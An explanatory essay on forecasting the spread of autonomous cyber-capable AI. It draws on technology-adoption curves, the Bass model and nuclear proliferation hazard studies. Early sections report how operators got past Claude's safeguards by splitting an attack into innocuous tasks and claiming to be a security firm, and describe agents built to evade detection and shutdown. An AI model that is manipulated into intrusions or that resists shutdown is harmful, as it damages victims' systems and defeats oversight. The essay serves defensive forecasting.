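# Forecasting the spread of autonomous cyber-capable AI: how the diffusion of capabilities across actors has been modelled

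## What spreads, to whom, and what a forecast has to predict

Autonomous cyber-capable AI can plan and carry out a multi-step cyber operation with little or no human direction. A cyber operation here means breaking into someone else's computers to spy, steal, extort or sabotage. A few laboratories with the most capable models, known as frontier models, reach these abilities first. Other actors (companies, states, criminal groups and individuals) reach them later. The length of the delay matters a great deal to anyone who runs a hospital network or a water utility and has to decide what to fix this year.

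Forecasters have tried to estimate the delay with methods from several older fields. Some fit curves to the adoption of past technologies. Others study which states sought nuclear weapons, how armies adopted new kinds of warfare, or what happened to earlier hacking tools after they leaked. A newer group of researchers tests AI models directly and tracks how much the models cost to run. The estimates are hard to compare, partly because the methods measure different things.

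### From adviser to operator

In the familiar use of AI for hacking, a chatbot gives advice. A hacker asks it for a phishing email or an explanation of an error message, then does the rest by hand. The hacker still plans the attack, makes the decisions and sets the pace of the work.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected on its own service in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose roughly thirty targets and built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI then inspected the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit their flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. It did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in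 at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes made up credentials or reported public information as secret, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to full autonomy. The campaign counts as a use of autonomous cyber-capable AI under the definition above, though people still picked the targets and reviewed the results.

In March 2026, Ee, Rosen and colleagues proposed a term for the strongest form of autonomous cyber-capable AI in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, runs whole campaigns by itself at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated hackers. It has to break into well-defended networks and keep itself going, which means setting up its own servers, finding computing power and money, coordinating its copies, avoiding detection and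 shutdown, and adapting when defenders respond. In the 2025 campaign, people handled much of the work of keeping the system going. Ee, Rosen and colleagues guessed that the first HACCAs might be feasible by about the end of the decade.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) discussed a closely related idea earlier, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They went through a standard seven-step description of a cyberattack and found existing AI tools for every step except the last, where the attacker decides what to do with the access and does it. In mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the remaining difficulty was joining the separate tools into one reliable system.

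The break-in half has advanced quickly since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and sets AI models to attack them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are much better evidence of what the models can do than of what a paying customer could get them to do. Ranges also don't test whether a system can pay for its own servers and stay hidden for months.

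### Ranking the actors

Ee and colleagues needed a measure of "top criminal group", and took one from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, sorts attacks into five operational-capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the same definitions, which come to this:

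| Level | Who typically works at it | People and time | Budget for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyists | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the organisation |
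| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

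The levels grade operations, and one actor can run operations at several levels. The top cyber states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for the few operations they care about most. By definition, each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. To rank actors, one has to grade the best operation each could mount.

A HACCA does at least the work of an OC3 operation, which takes ten experienced hackers several months. A forecast therefore uses the scale to describe both an actor's own people and money and, separately, the attacks the actor can launch once it has the AI. Today those two levels mostly match. The worry is that they will no longer match as HACCAs spread, and that a lone professional at OC2 will start to mount campaigns that used to require a syndicate.

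Early signs of this have appeared in individual parts of an attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which is the whole budget of an OC1 operation. However, an exploit is only a small part of a campaign, and the price doesn't account for the skill of the person directing the model.

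### Four stages and a sum

Spread happens in four stages. Arrival is the moment when the capability first exists anywhere. Access comes when a given actor can obtain it, adoption when that actor has made it work, and use when the actor employs it against someone. For any one actor, the date of first use is then a simple sum:

date of first use = date of arrival + access delay + adoption delay + use delay

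The access delay depends heavily on other people, such as the developers who decide what to release and how well to guard it. The adoption delay depends on the actor's adoption capacity, which is the money and organisational ability it needs to turn access into a working capability. The use delay depends on whether the actor has a reason and an opportunity to use that capability. A state may hold a working tool for years without using it because it fears retaliation or because using the tool would reveal that it exists.

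Take two actors, with invented figures in months:

| | Intelligence service | Ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|
| Access delay | 2 | 8 |
| Adoption delay | 4 | 6 |
| Use delay | 18 | 1 |
| First use, months after arrival | 24 | 15 |

The service gets early access through a contract with a developer, builds a working system quickly, and then waits for a target worth the risk. The gang has to wait for a public release and takes longer to get a system running, but then attacks almost at once. Someone who predicted both access dates perfectly and treated them as attack dates would expect the service to strike six months before the gang, but it actually strikes nine months after.

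The same figures show that a large change in one stage can have little effect on the total delay. Suppose a developer releases its model early and the gang's access delay halves from eight months to four. First use then moves from month 15 to month 11, about a quarter sooner. If the gang were so disorganised that adoption took thirty months, first use would move from month 39 to month 35, only about a tenth sooner.

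In practice, these delays can overlap. A group can build its system around today's weaker model and swap in a better one on the day it appears, which shrinks the adoption delay to almost nothing. Some delays never end, because many actors that could have the capability will not want it. Outsiders can also find it hard to date a capability's arrival, because a developer may have a model for months before anyone else tests it.

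### Routes to access

An actor can buy, download, steal, copy or build the capability, and can also pick up pieces that other people have built around it.

Buying access is the simplest way to get the capability. The customer needs an account, some money and a way past the provider's safeguards. The operators in the 2025 campaign split their attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. But a provider can revoke access, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. Safeguards can also block defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a downloadable model to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent because the Anthropic model it preferred refused to do the forensic work.

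Downloading applies to open-weight models, whose parameters (the "weights", the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can copy, run and modify without permission. According to NTIA, a US government agency, the recipient may run the model on its own hardware or rented hardware, and in either case the developer is less able to monitor use than with a hosted service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer limit how a downloaded copy is used, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or withdraw it. The new owner can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to attack tools and pass it on. Hardware is still a constraint, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that people who run models locally mostly have to use small ones, which are weaker than the frontier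 models they could rent.

An actor who steals a frontier model's weights has the model itself. RAND counted 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, and judged eight of them likely to be beyond any operation below OC4. A criminal syndicate could at least conceivably carry out the other thirty against a company with ordinary defences. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and people who know how to run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats computing power as a weak barrier, since a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that no authority monitors. If only a small group held the weights, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

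A developer can also partly copy a model without stealing it, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires steady access to the stronger model, a weaker model to improve, and the computing power to train it. RAND listed distillation as an attack in 2024, but the experts it consulted mostly agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific methods was very uncertain.

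Building a frontier model independently is the most demanding route, since it requires many chips, data, and researchers, who are scarce everywhere. Leaked know-how can reduce these requirements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so an actor who learns a rival's methods may save years of work. Methods can also leak more easily than weights, which are huge files kept in a few guarded places, because someone can reveal a method in a conversation or on a screen glimpsed in a café. The experts in that study thought even an OC1 attacker could feasibly exploit several such leaks, because they depend more on other people's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

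The last route is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to pursue long tasks. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) argues that testing models alone understates the danger, and that assessments should cover the whole system, including its tools and degree of autonomy. Leaked or shared scaffolding is useful only to someone who already has a model to run in it. It spares them much of the integration work that Dubber and Lazar saw as the remaining hurdle, so it speeds up adoption more than access.

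The routes also differ in how many actors gain access at once. An open-weight release gives everyone access on the same day, so the differences that matter to a forecaster are in adoption and use. A theft gives access to one actor, which has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

### A lag, a hazard and a count

Forecasters mostly estimate one of three quantities. One is the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a named second group of models or actors. Researchers measure it by giving both groups the same tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for example, compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. Such a lag is good evidence of how long people who rely on downloadable models wait for access to a capability. It doesn't show how long a gang will take to get the model working, or whether the gang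 will try.

A hazard is the probability that an actor acquires a capability in a given period, if it has not done so before. Researchers can use long historical records of which actors acquired something and which did not, such as states and nuclear weapons, to look for the effect of wealth, rivals or allies. Hazards are mainly relevant to adoption. Cost models are relevant here too, since a falling price should raise the hazard for actors who previously could not afford the capability.

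A count is the number of actors that have adopted a technology by a certain date. Forecasters usually estimate it by fitting a curve to the adoption of earlier technologies. The curve needs a ceiling, which is the number of actors that will ever adopt. Comparisons of military innovations help estimate this ceiling because they include armies that never adopted the innovation.

When many actors each have a small chance of acquiring a HACCA, it can be almost certain that at least one will. If fifty criminal groups each have an independent 3 per cent chance of acquiring one next year, the expected number of new adopters is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. RAND gives the same warning about its own scores, which rate the feasibility of a single operation, because the odds of at least one success rise with the number of attempts. Independence is doubtful,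 though. If all fifty groups are waiting for the same open-weight release, they will tend to succeed or fail together. With the same 3 per cent average, the chance of at least one success is then below 78 per cent, but the chance of many successes at once is much higher than if the groups were independent.

Evidence of use comes from incident reports, which often appear long after an attack begins. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company like Anthropic can see only how people use its own models. Use therefore began no later than the first reported attack, and may have begun much earlier.

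## Adoption curves fitted to past technologies

The number of adopters of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, because adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as fewer potential adopters remain. Forecasters extend the fitted curve into the future or use its shape to predict how a new technology will spread.

### Corn and locomotives

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some American farmers switched to hybrid seed so much earlier than others. Hybrid seed comes from crossing specially bred parent lines, and it raised yields by roughly 15 to 20 per cent. Iowa farmers planted it on 6 per cent of their corn land in 1935 and on 90 per cent in 1940, when farmers in Alabama had barely started. Griliches fitted the same curve, the logistic, to 31 states:

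P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed at time t. K is the ceiling at which the share eventually settles, b is the slope, which sets how fast it gets there, and the constant a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share grows at a rate of bP(1 − P/K), so growth depends on both how far adoption has gone and how much room is left. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting date. Griliches defined the origin as the date when the curve reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling.

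| State | Origin | Slope | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 3.9 | 100% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 7.8 | 80% |

The starting date of each adoption curve depended on when suitable seed became available. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to places with large corn markets. Good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s, so *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) points out that it makes little sense to blame southern farmers for adopting them late. The slope depended on profit. A 15 per cent gain in yield means more bushels on good land than on poor land, and farmers notice a big difference more easily. Even so, almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrids on the first try. Profit also explained much of the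 variation in ceilings, which stayed at about 30 to 60 per cent in the low-yielding western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

In the terms used for AI, the curve's origin mostly measures access and its slope mostly measures adoption. A low count of states with autonomous cyber-capable AI could reflect limited access or slow adoption. The difference matters because a single open-weight release can immediately end a shortage of access, while a shortage of the skilled staff needed for adoption takes years to fix.

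Griliches fitted his curves after most of the adoption had already happened, an advantage that a forecaster lacks. He found each curve's ceiling, K, by plotting the data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points fell on a straight line. He treated the curves as a way to summarize the data, a bit more sophisticated than an average, and expected the ceilings to move if better hybrids became available.

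In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly innovations spread among firms. Metcalfe describes the study, which covered twelve innovations in four industries, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation, though this varied widely. Mansfield assumed that the share of remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs to install. With some simplification, this assumption produces a logistic curve. Profitability and installation cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in how fast the innovations spread.

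Adopters can also take years to go from first using a technology to relying on it. Mansfield studied thirty randomly chosen railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, and more than 70 per cent of them took over eight years to complete the change. A count of adopters does not measure the extent of use, so a state with one working agent in a laboratory would count the same as a state running hundreds of campaigns.

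Metcalfe also warns against inferring the cause of spread from the shape of the curve. The slope and ceiling can change because suppliers expand and the technology improves, partly through use. This is a serious problem for AI. Successive OpenAI models performed very differently on AISI's hardest range, so two states that "adopt an AI hacking system" a year apart may be adopting systems with very different capabilities.

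### The Bass model

The logistic curve can't explain the first adopter, because it assumes that growth depends on existing adopters. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, addressed this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by modelling two reasons to buy, one independent of earlier buyers and one influenced by them.

Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The Bass model sets the hazard for everyone who has not yet adopted at

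p + qF(t)

The first term, p, is the coefficient of innovation, which covers actors who adopt regardless of what others do. The second, q, is the coefficient of imitation, and its effect grows with the number of existing adopters. For states, p might include an intelligence service that builds an attack system because it has the money and a list of targets. Imitation might include fear of a rival or just the discovery that attack systems work, and the model combines all these reasons in q.

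Only the share 1 − F is still available to adopt, so adoption proceeds at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Setting p to zero gives logistic growth again. To solve the full equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F), split the resulting fraction into two simpler ones, and integrate from F(0) = 0:

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

Rearranging for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p)e^−(p+q)t)

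The forecast number of adopters is F(t) multiplied by the ceiling, m. As long as q is larger than p, adoption is fastest at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* lists video recorders and answering machines as other successes. These products had public sales figures and huge numbers of buyers.

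Suppose that forty states might eventually run autonomous cyber-capable AI, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per year. (All three numbers are invented.) At the start, each state has a hazard of about 2 per cent a year, which gives 0.8 expected adoptions a year across all forty. After the first state adopts, the hazard for each of the others rises to 3 per cent. Once twenty have adopted, it is 22 per cent.

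The rate of adoption peaks after ln(20)/0.42, or about 7.1 years, when nineteen states have the capability and 4.4 more are acquiring it each year. If p is only 0.01, the peak moves to ln(40)/0.41, or about 9.0 years.

| Years after arrival | Adopters if p = 0.02 | Adopters if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| 15 | 38.5 | 36.8 |

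Halving p roughly halves the count for the first few years but hardly changes it by year 15. Defenders probably care most about those early years, when there is least evidence about p.

One response is to use p and q values from older products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. Putting those ranges into the formula for t* gives a peak about 5 to 16.5 years after launch. Where the predicted peak falls in that range depends mainly on which older product the forecaster thinks AI resembles.

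### How long countries have taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they took up newer technologies faster than older ones.

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), therefore measured arrival time and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies and 139 countries. In their model, later arrival shifts a country's adoption curve to the right, and lighter use shifts it down. They found that arrival lags had been converging between rich and poor countries while intensity of use had been diverging.

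In 2026, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The table below lists some of their estimates. The last column shows how intensively developing economies use each technology, as a percentage of the level in advanced economies.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Relative intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
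| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Lags have fallen so far that a 45-year average would be a poor guide to AI. The intensity figures are harder to interpret. Among technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies fell further behind in use with each newer invention. After 1990 the gap closes, but that result is based on three generations of mobile network. The data also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they connect, so this is closer to a measure of access than of use. The internet and personal computers look more like AI in this respect, since people have to actively use them, and developing economies still use both about half as intensively as advanced ones.

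Consumer AI should therefore reach countries very quickly, but gaps in use between countries should last a long time. A hosted model needs no new cables or towers and can reach any connected country on the day its developer offers it there. How people in each country use it depends on skills, equipment and money.

National averages are a poorer guide to government hackers, however. An intelligence service needs a few hundred skilled people and access to computing power, which it can have even in a country where most firms lack both. The historical samples, on the other hand, may lead forecasters to overestimate spread. Fink and colleagues followed earlier studies in choosing major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so a technology that governments try to keep from spreading would probably not have been included.

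The order in which countries adopt a technology may be easier to predict than the dates. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries rank very similarly from one technology to the next, and that spread stops following a logistic curve once the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses the technology. So a curve that closely fits the number of states with a working agent could still be quite wrong about the number of attacks.

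### Fitting a curve before the peak

The examples so far have used either invented parameters or nearly complete adoption curves. A forecaster working on AI would instead have to estimate p, q and m from the first few adopters.

A world of eighty potential adopters with p = 0.01 would at first look almost the same as the forty-state example. Both curves give 2.4 adopters after two years. After three years the counts are 4.3 in the forty-state example and 4.5 in the larger world, a difference no intelligence agency could detect. After ten years they are 30 and 47. The early counts depend almost entirely on the product of p and m, so they give very little information about m on its own.

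Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that the resulting errors tend to go in one direction. They noticed that estimated ceilings are often suspiciously close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. When they added later observations for twelve real innovations, a 10 per cent rise in observed adoption was associated with an increase of about 5 per cent in the estimated ceiling. The estimate of q fell by about 10 per cent and that of p rose by 15 per cent.

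They then ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right, so that any error had to come from the fitting. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimated ceiling and p could each be 20 per cent too low, and q 30 per cent too high. Noisy data, few data points and an early cut-off all affected the size of the bias. When the two researchers added free parameters to the models for six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

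In the forty-state example, errors of that size would give a ceiling of 32, with p = 0.016 and q = 0.52. The forecast peak would be only slightly early, at 6.5 years instead of 7.1, but the forecast for the tail would be worse. The forecaster would expect about four more states to acquire the capability after year ten, when the actual number would be nearly ten.

Adding a fifth to every estimated ceiling is not a reliable correction, because Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift either way. As data accumulate, the estimated ceiling falls if adopters differ more than the Bass model allows and rises if they differ less. States and criminal gangs are certainly varied, but nobody knows beforehand how that variety will affect the curve.

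### Few, secretive adopters that watch each other

The assumptions fail for weapons in other ways too. First, there are very few adopters. Individual luck averages out when millions of households buy televisions, but not when there are only forty states. If the hazards in the example are treated as real odds, the fifth state adopts after 3.8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years. That spread remains even if the forecaster knows p, q and the ceiling exactly.

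Secrecy lowers the fitted ceiling further, adding to the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien identified. RAND observed that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so the count of recent adopters will always be too low. On a graph, that undercount looks just like adoption slowing down. National cyber forces are easier to count, but founding one is not the same as acquiring an autonomous agent.

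In the forty-state example, each adopter adds the same one percentage point to every other state's yearly hazard. In reality, India's adoption would matter much more to Pakistan than to Portugal. Adoption can also discourage others, for instance if a powerful state promises to protect its allies or sabotages a rival's programme. A single q can't represent these effects, which is one reason researchers on nuclear proliferation prefer hazards that vary with each state's circumstances.

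An open-weight release can speed up adoption suddenly, in a way that data from before the release can't predict. Suppose four of the forty states have already adopted when somebody publishes a capable model, and p jumps from 0.02 to 0.2. The expected rate rises from 2.2 new adopters a year to 8.6. To anticipate this, a forecaster would have to predict the release itself and then guess how much it would raise p.

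### A logistic model of AI and the bomb

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used a logistic curve to model how AI might change the chance that a state develops nuclear weapons in secret. Their curve tracks a capability, whereas Griliches and Bass tracked adopters. It starts at 20 on an abstract scale and rises towards a ceiling of 120 as AI and other technologies make a weapons programme easier to hide. The detection ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven.

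The gap between the two numbers sets the chance of catching a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The gap is positive when the hiders are ahead. Under this formula, the share of programmes caught falls steeply as the gap grows, from 98 per cent when the detectors lead by ten points to 12 per cent when they trail by ten. Together, states attempt secret programmes at a base rate of 0.05 a year. In some versions, that rate can quadruple once the hiders are far enough ahead, which Allison and Herzog call opportunism. They also tried a "moonshot" in which governments spend heavily on detection early.

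The table shows the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Growth of AI-related capability | Base rate only | With opportunism | With opportunism and detection moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubles in 3 years) | 16% | 16% | close to 0 |
| Medium (doubles in about 2 years) | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast (doubles in 7 months) | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these results can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. Once the hiders are clearly ahead, about 90 per cent of attempts escape detection, so undetected programmes accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. In the slow case, the hiders overtake after about 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years yield 0.17 expected programmes, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e^−0.17). In the fast case, they overtake after roughly one year, which gives 0.40 expected programmes and a 33 per cent chance. The logistic curve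 does little more than set the date when the hiders overtake. The jump to 76 per cent comes almost entirely from the fourfold increase in attempts, which Allison and Herzog chose because it was plausible, not because of any precedent.

The base rate matters just as much. To support the model's rate of 0.05 a year, Allison and Herzog counted four secret nuclear efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, or 0.11 a year. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose efforts began before 1991, gives 0.06. Whether to count those two is a judgement, and using 0.11 in the model raises the slow case without opportunism from 16 to 31 per cent and the fast case with opportunism from 76 to 96 per cent.

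Allison and Herzog offer the index as a way to organise thinking about the race between hiding and detection, and say it isn't meant to predict anything. They also acknowledge that decisions to seek nuclear weapons are not independent events, and that their base rate leaves out the rivalries and alliances behind those decisions.

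## Statistical studies of which states sought nuclear weapons

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure the rivalries and alliances that Allison and Herzog left out of their base rate. These studies mainly use event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. It estimates each state's hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons, which can change from year to year.

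### From country-years to hazards

The researcher starts by listing every state in every year when it did not yet have the bomb, with each entry called a country-year. Pakistan has an entry for each year until it acquires a weapon and none afterwards, while Egypt has one for every year until the study ends. The method uses the fact that Egypt had no bomb by then, without assuming that it will never get one.

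Each country-year also has a set of covariates, which are facts that might raise or lower the hazard, such as whether the state had a long-standing rival that year. The usual model is

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the covariates and the b's are coefficients that the researcher estimates. If a covariate is a simple yes or no, switching it to yes multiplies the hazard by e^b, the hazard ratio. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the hazard and one of −0.69 halves it.

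The version named after the statistician David Cox makes its estimates by comparing each state that acquires the bomb with all the states that still lack it at that point. Suppose 100 states lack the bomb and ten of them have had foreign help. If help makes no difference, the chance that the next state to acquire the bomb is one of those ten is 10 per cent. If help multiplies the hazard by eight, the chance is 80/(80 + 90), or 47 per cent. The researcher chooses the coefficients that make the actual sequence of acquisitions most likely.

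A small annual hazard adds up over time. At 1 per cent a year, the chance that a state acquires the bomb within 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Doubling the hazard to 2 per cent raises that chance to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. The chance slightly less than doubles because a state can acquire its first bomb only once. If the hazard is 1 per cent for ten years, then doubles for the next ten because an ally withdraws its protection, the 20-year chance is 26 per cent.

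### Industry, rivals and protectors

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided proliferation into the stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. Using data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000, they found that proliferation was associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy.

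Coles, Dalton and colleagues, who later built a forecasting model on the same data, report the sizes of these effects in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation* (2011). Industry mattered most for the last stage, acquisition. States that made their own steel and had more than a set amount of electricity generating capacity had about 24 times the hazard of states that didn't. An enduring rivalry multiplied the hazard by 8.4, and a defence pact with a great power cut it by 64 per cent.

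Only the industrial effect is clearly distinguishable from chance in that model. If defence pacts had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 22 per cent of the time. Singh and Way also ran a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of acquisition directly, and in that model both pacts and rivalries were significant at the strictest level. Confidence in the effect of defence pacts therefore depends partly on the choice of model.

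In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) studied separately which states have a weapons programme and which of those states have weapons. They sorted their covariates into opportunity (know-how, materials, money) and willingness (threats, domestic politics, status). Security concerns and technical capability helped to explain which states had programmes. Among those states, security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons.

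That division is useful for AI because the factors that lead an intelligence service to start building an attack system may differ from those that let it finish. A model that predicts only the final outcome cannot separate the two. The nuclear studies also stop at acquisition, so their hazard estimates do not help predict the delay between acquiring a capability and using it.

### Help from abroad

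A state can develop nuclear weapons faster with another state's help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant to produce that material. Ordinary research reactors and scientific exchanges don't count. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

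In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic-energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a much larger reactor and a plutonium plant, handed over a weapon design and trained Israeli scientists, and by 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. Suppliers also provide practical experience. Chinese technicians who helped Pakistan with uranium enrichment in the early 1980s stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, with little outside help, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and never got a bomb.

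Kroenig's sample has 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. Three of the twelve recipients of nuclear assistance (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 or so countries. In a model with no other covariates, assistance multiplies the hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons by about 28. That figure is far too high because recipients already differed from other countries. Industrialised states account for three quarters of the country-years with assistance but under a quarter of the rest, and the shares for states in enduring rivalries are nearly the same. With controls for these differences, the hazard ratio falls to 8.1.

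The table compares his hazard ratios with Singh and Way's. A ratio above 1 means a higher hazard. The last column covers only the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme.

| Covariate | Singh and Way | Kroenig, all states | Kroenig, states with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity | 24 | 31 | 26 |
| Enduring rivalry | 8.4 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Powerful or nuclear-armed ally | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
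| Sensitive assistance | not tested | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Kroenig took most of his control variables from Singh and Way, so the agreement between the columns is weaker support than it looks. The ratios also multiply a very low average hazard, since nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is about 0.15 per cent a year, or 3 per cent over 20 years. Multiplying that hazard by 8.1 raises the 20-year chance to 22 per cent, which is a serious increase, but most recipients would still not acquire a bomb.

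Nine acquisitions are also very few to estimate from, especially as Kroenig's main model has nine covariates. His standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of assistance of 2.3 to 28, expressed as a ratio. For states that already had programmes, the interval is about 1.1 to 17. These intervals are fairly good evidence that assistance makes acquisition more likely, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain.

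Kroenig's result for democracy is a good reason for caution. Each point on a twenty-point democracy scale raises the hazard by 12 per cent, which he calls a smaller impact. But the effect compounds, so moving from one end of the scale to the other multiplies the hazard by nearly ten, more than sensitive assistance does. Way and Weeks (2012) noted in *Making it Personal* that earlier studies had repeatedly found little or no effect of regime type on the decision to pursue nuclear weapons. Democracy may matter only at the last step, but a handful of early nuclear democracies could also produce Kroenig's result.

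It is also hard to know how much of the estimated effect of assistance comes from recipients' determination to get the bomb, because suppliers choose whom to help. In other work, Kroenig found that states are more likely to help when they share an enemy with the recipient, and having an enemy is also a reason to want the bomb. He tried to deal with this by matching recipients with similar states that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. Matching can balance wealth and rivalries, but not a government's determination, which nobody has measured year by year. I therefore put more weight on the lower ratio for states that already had programmes, where differences in determination should be smaller.

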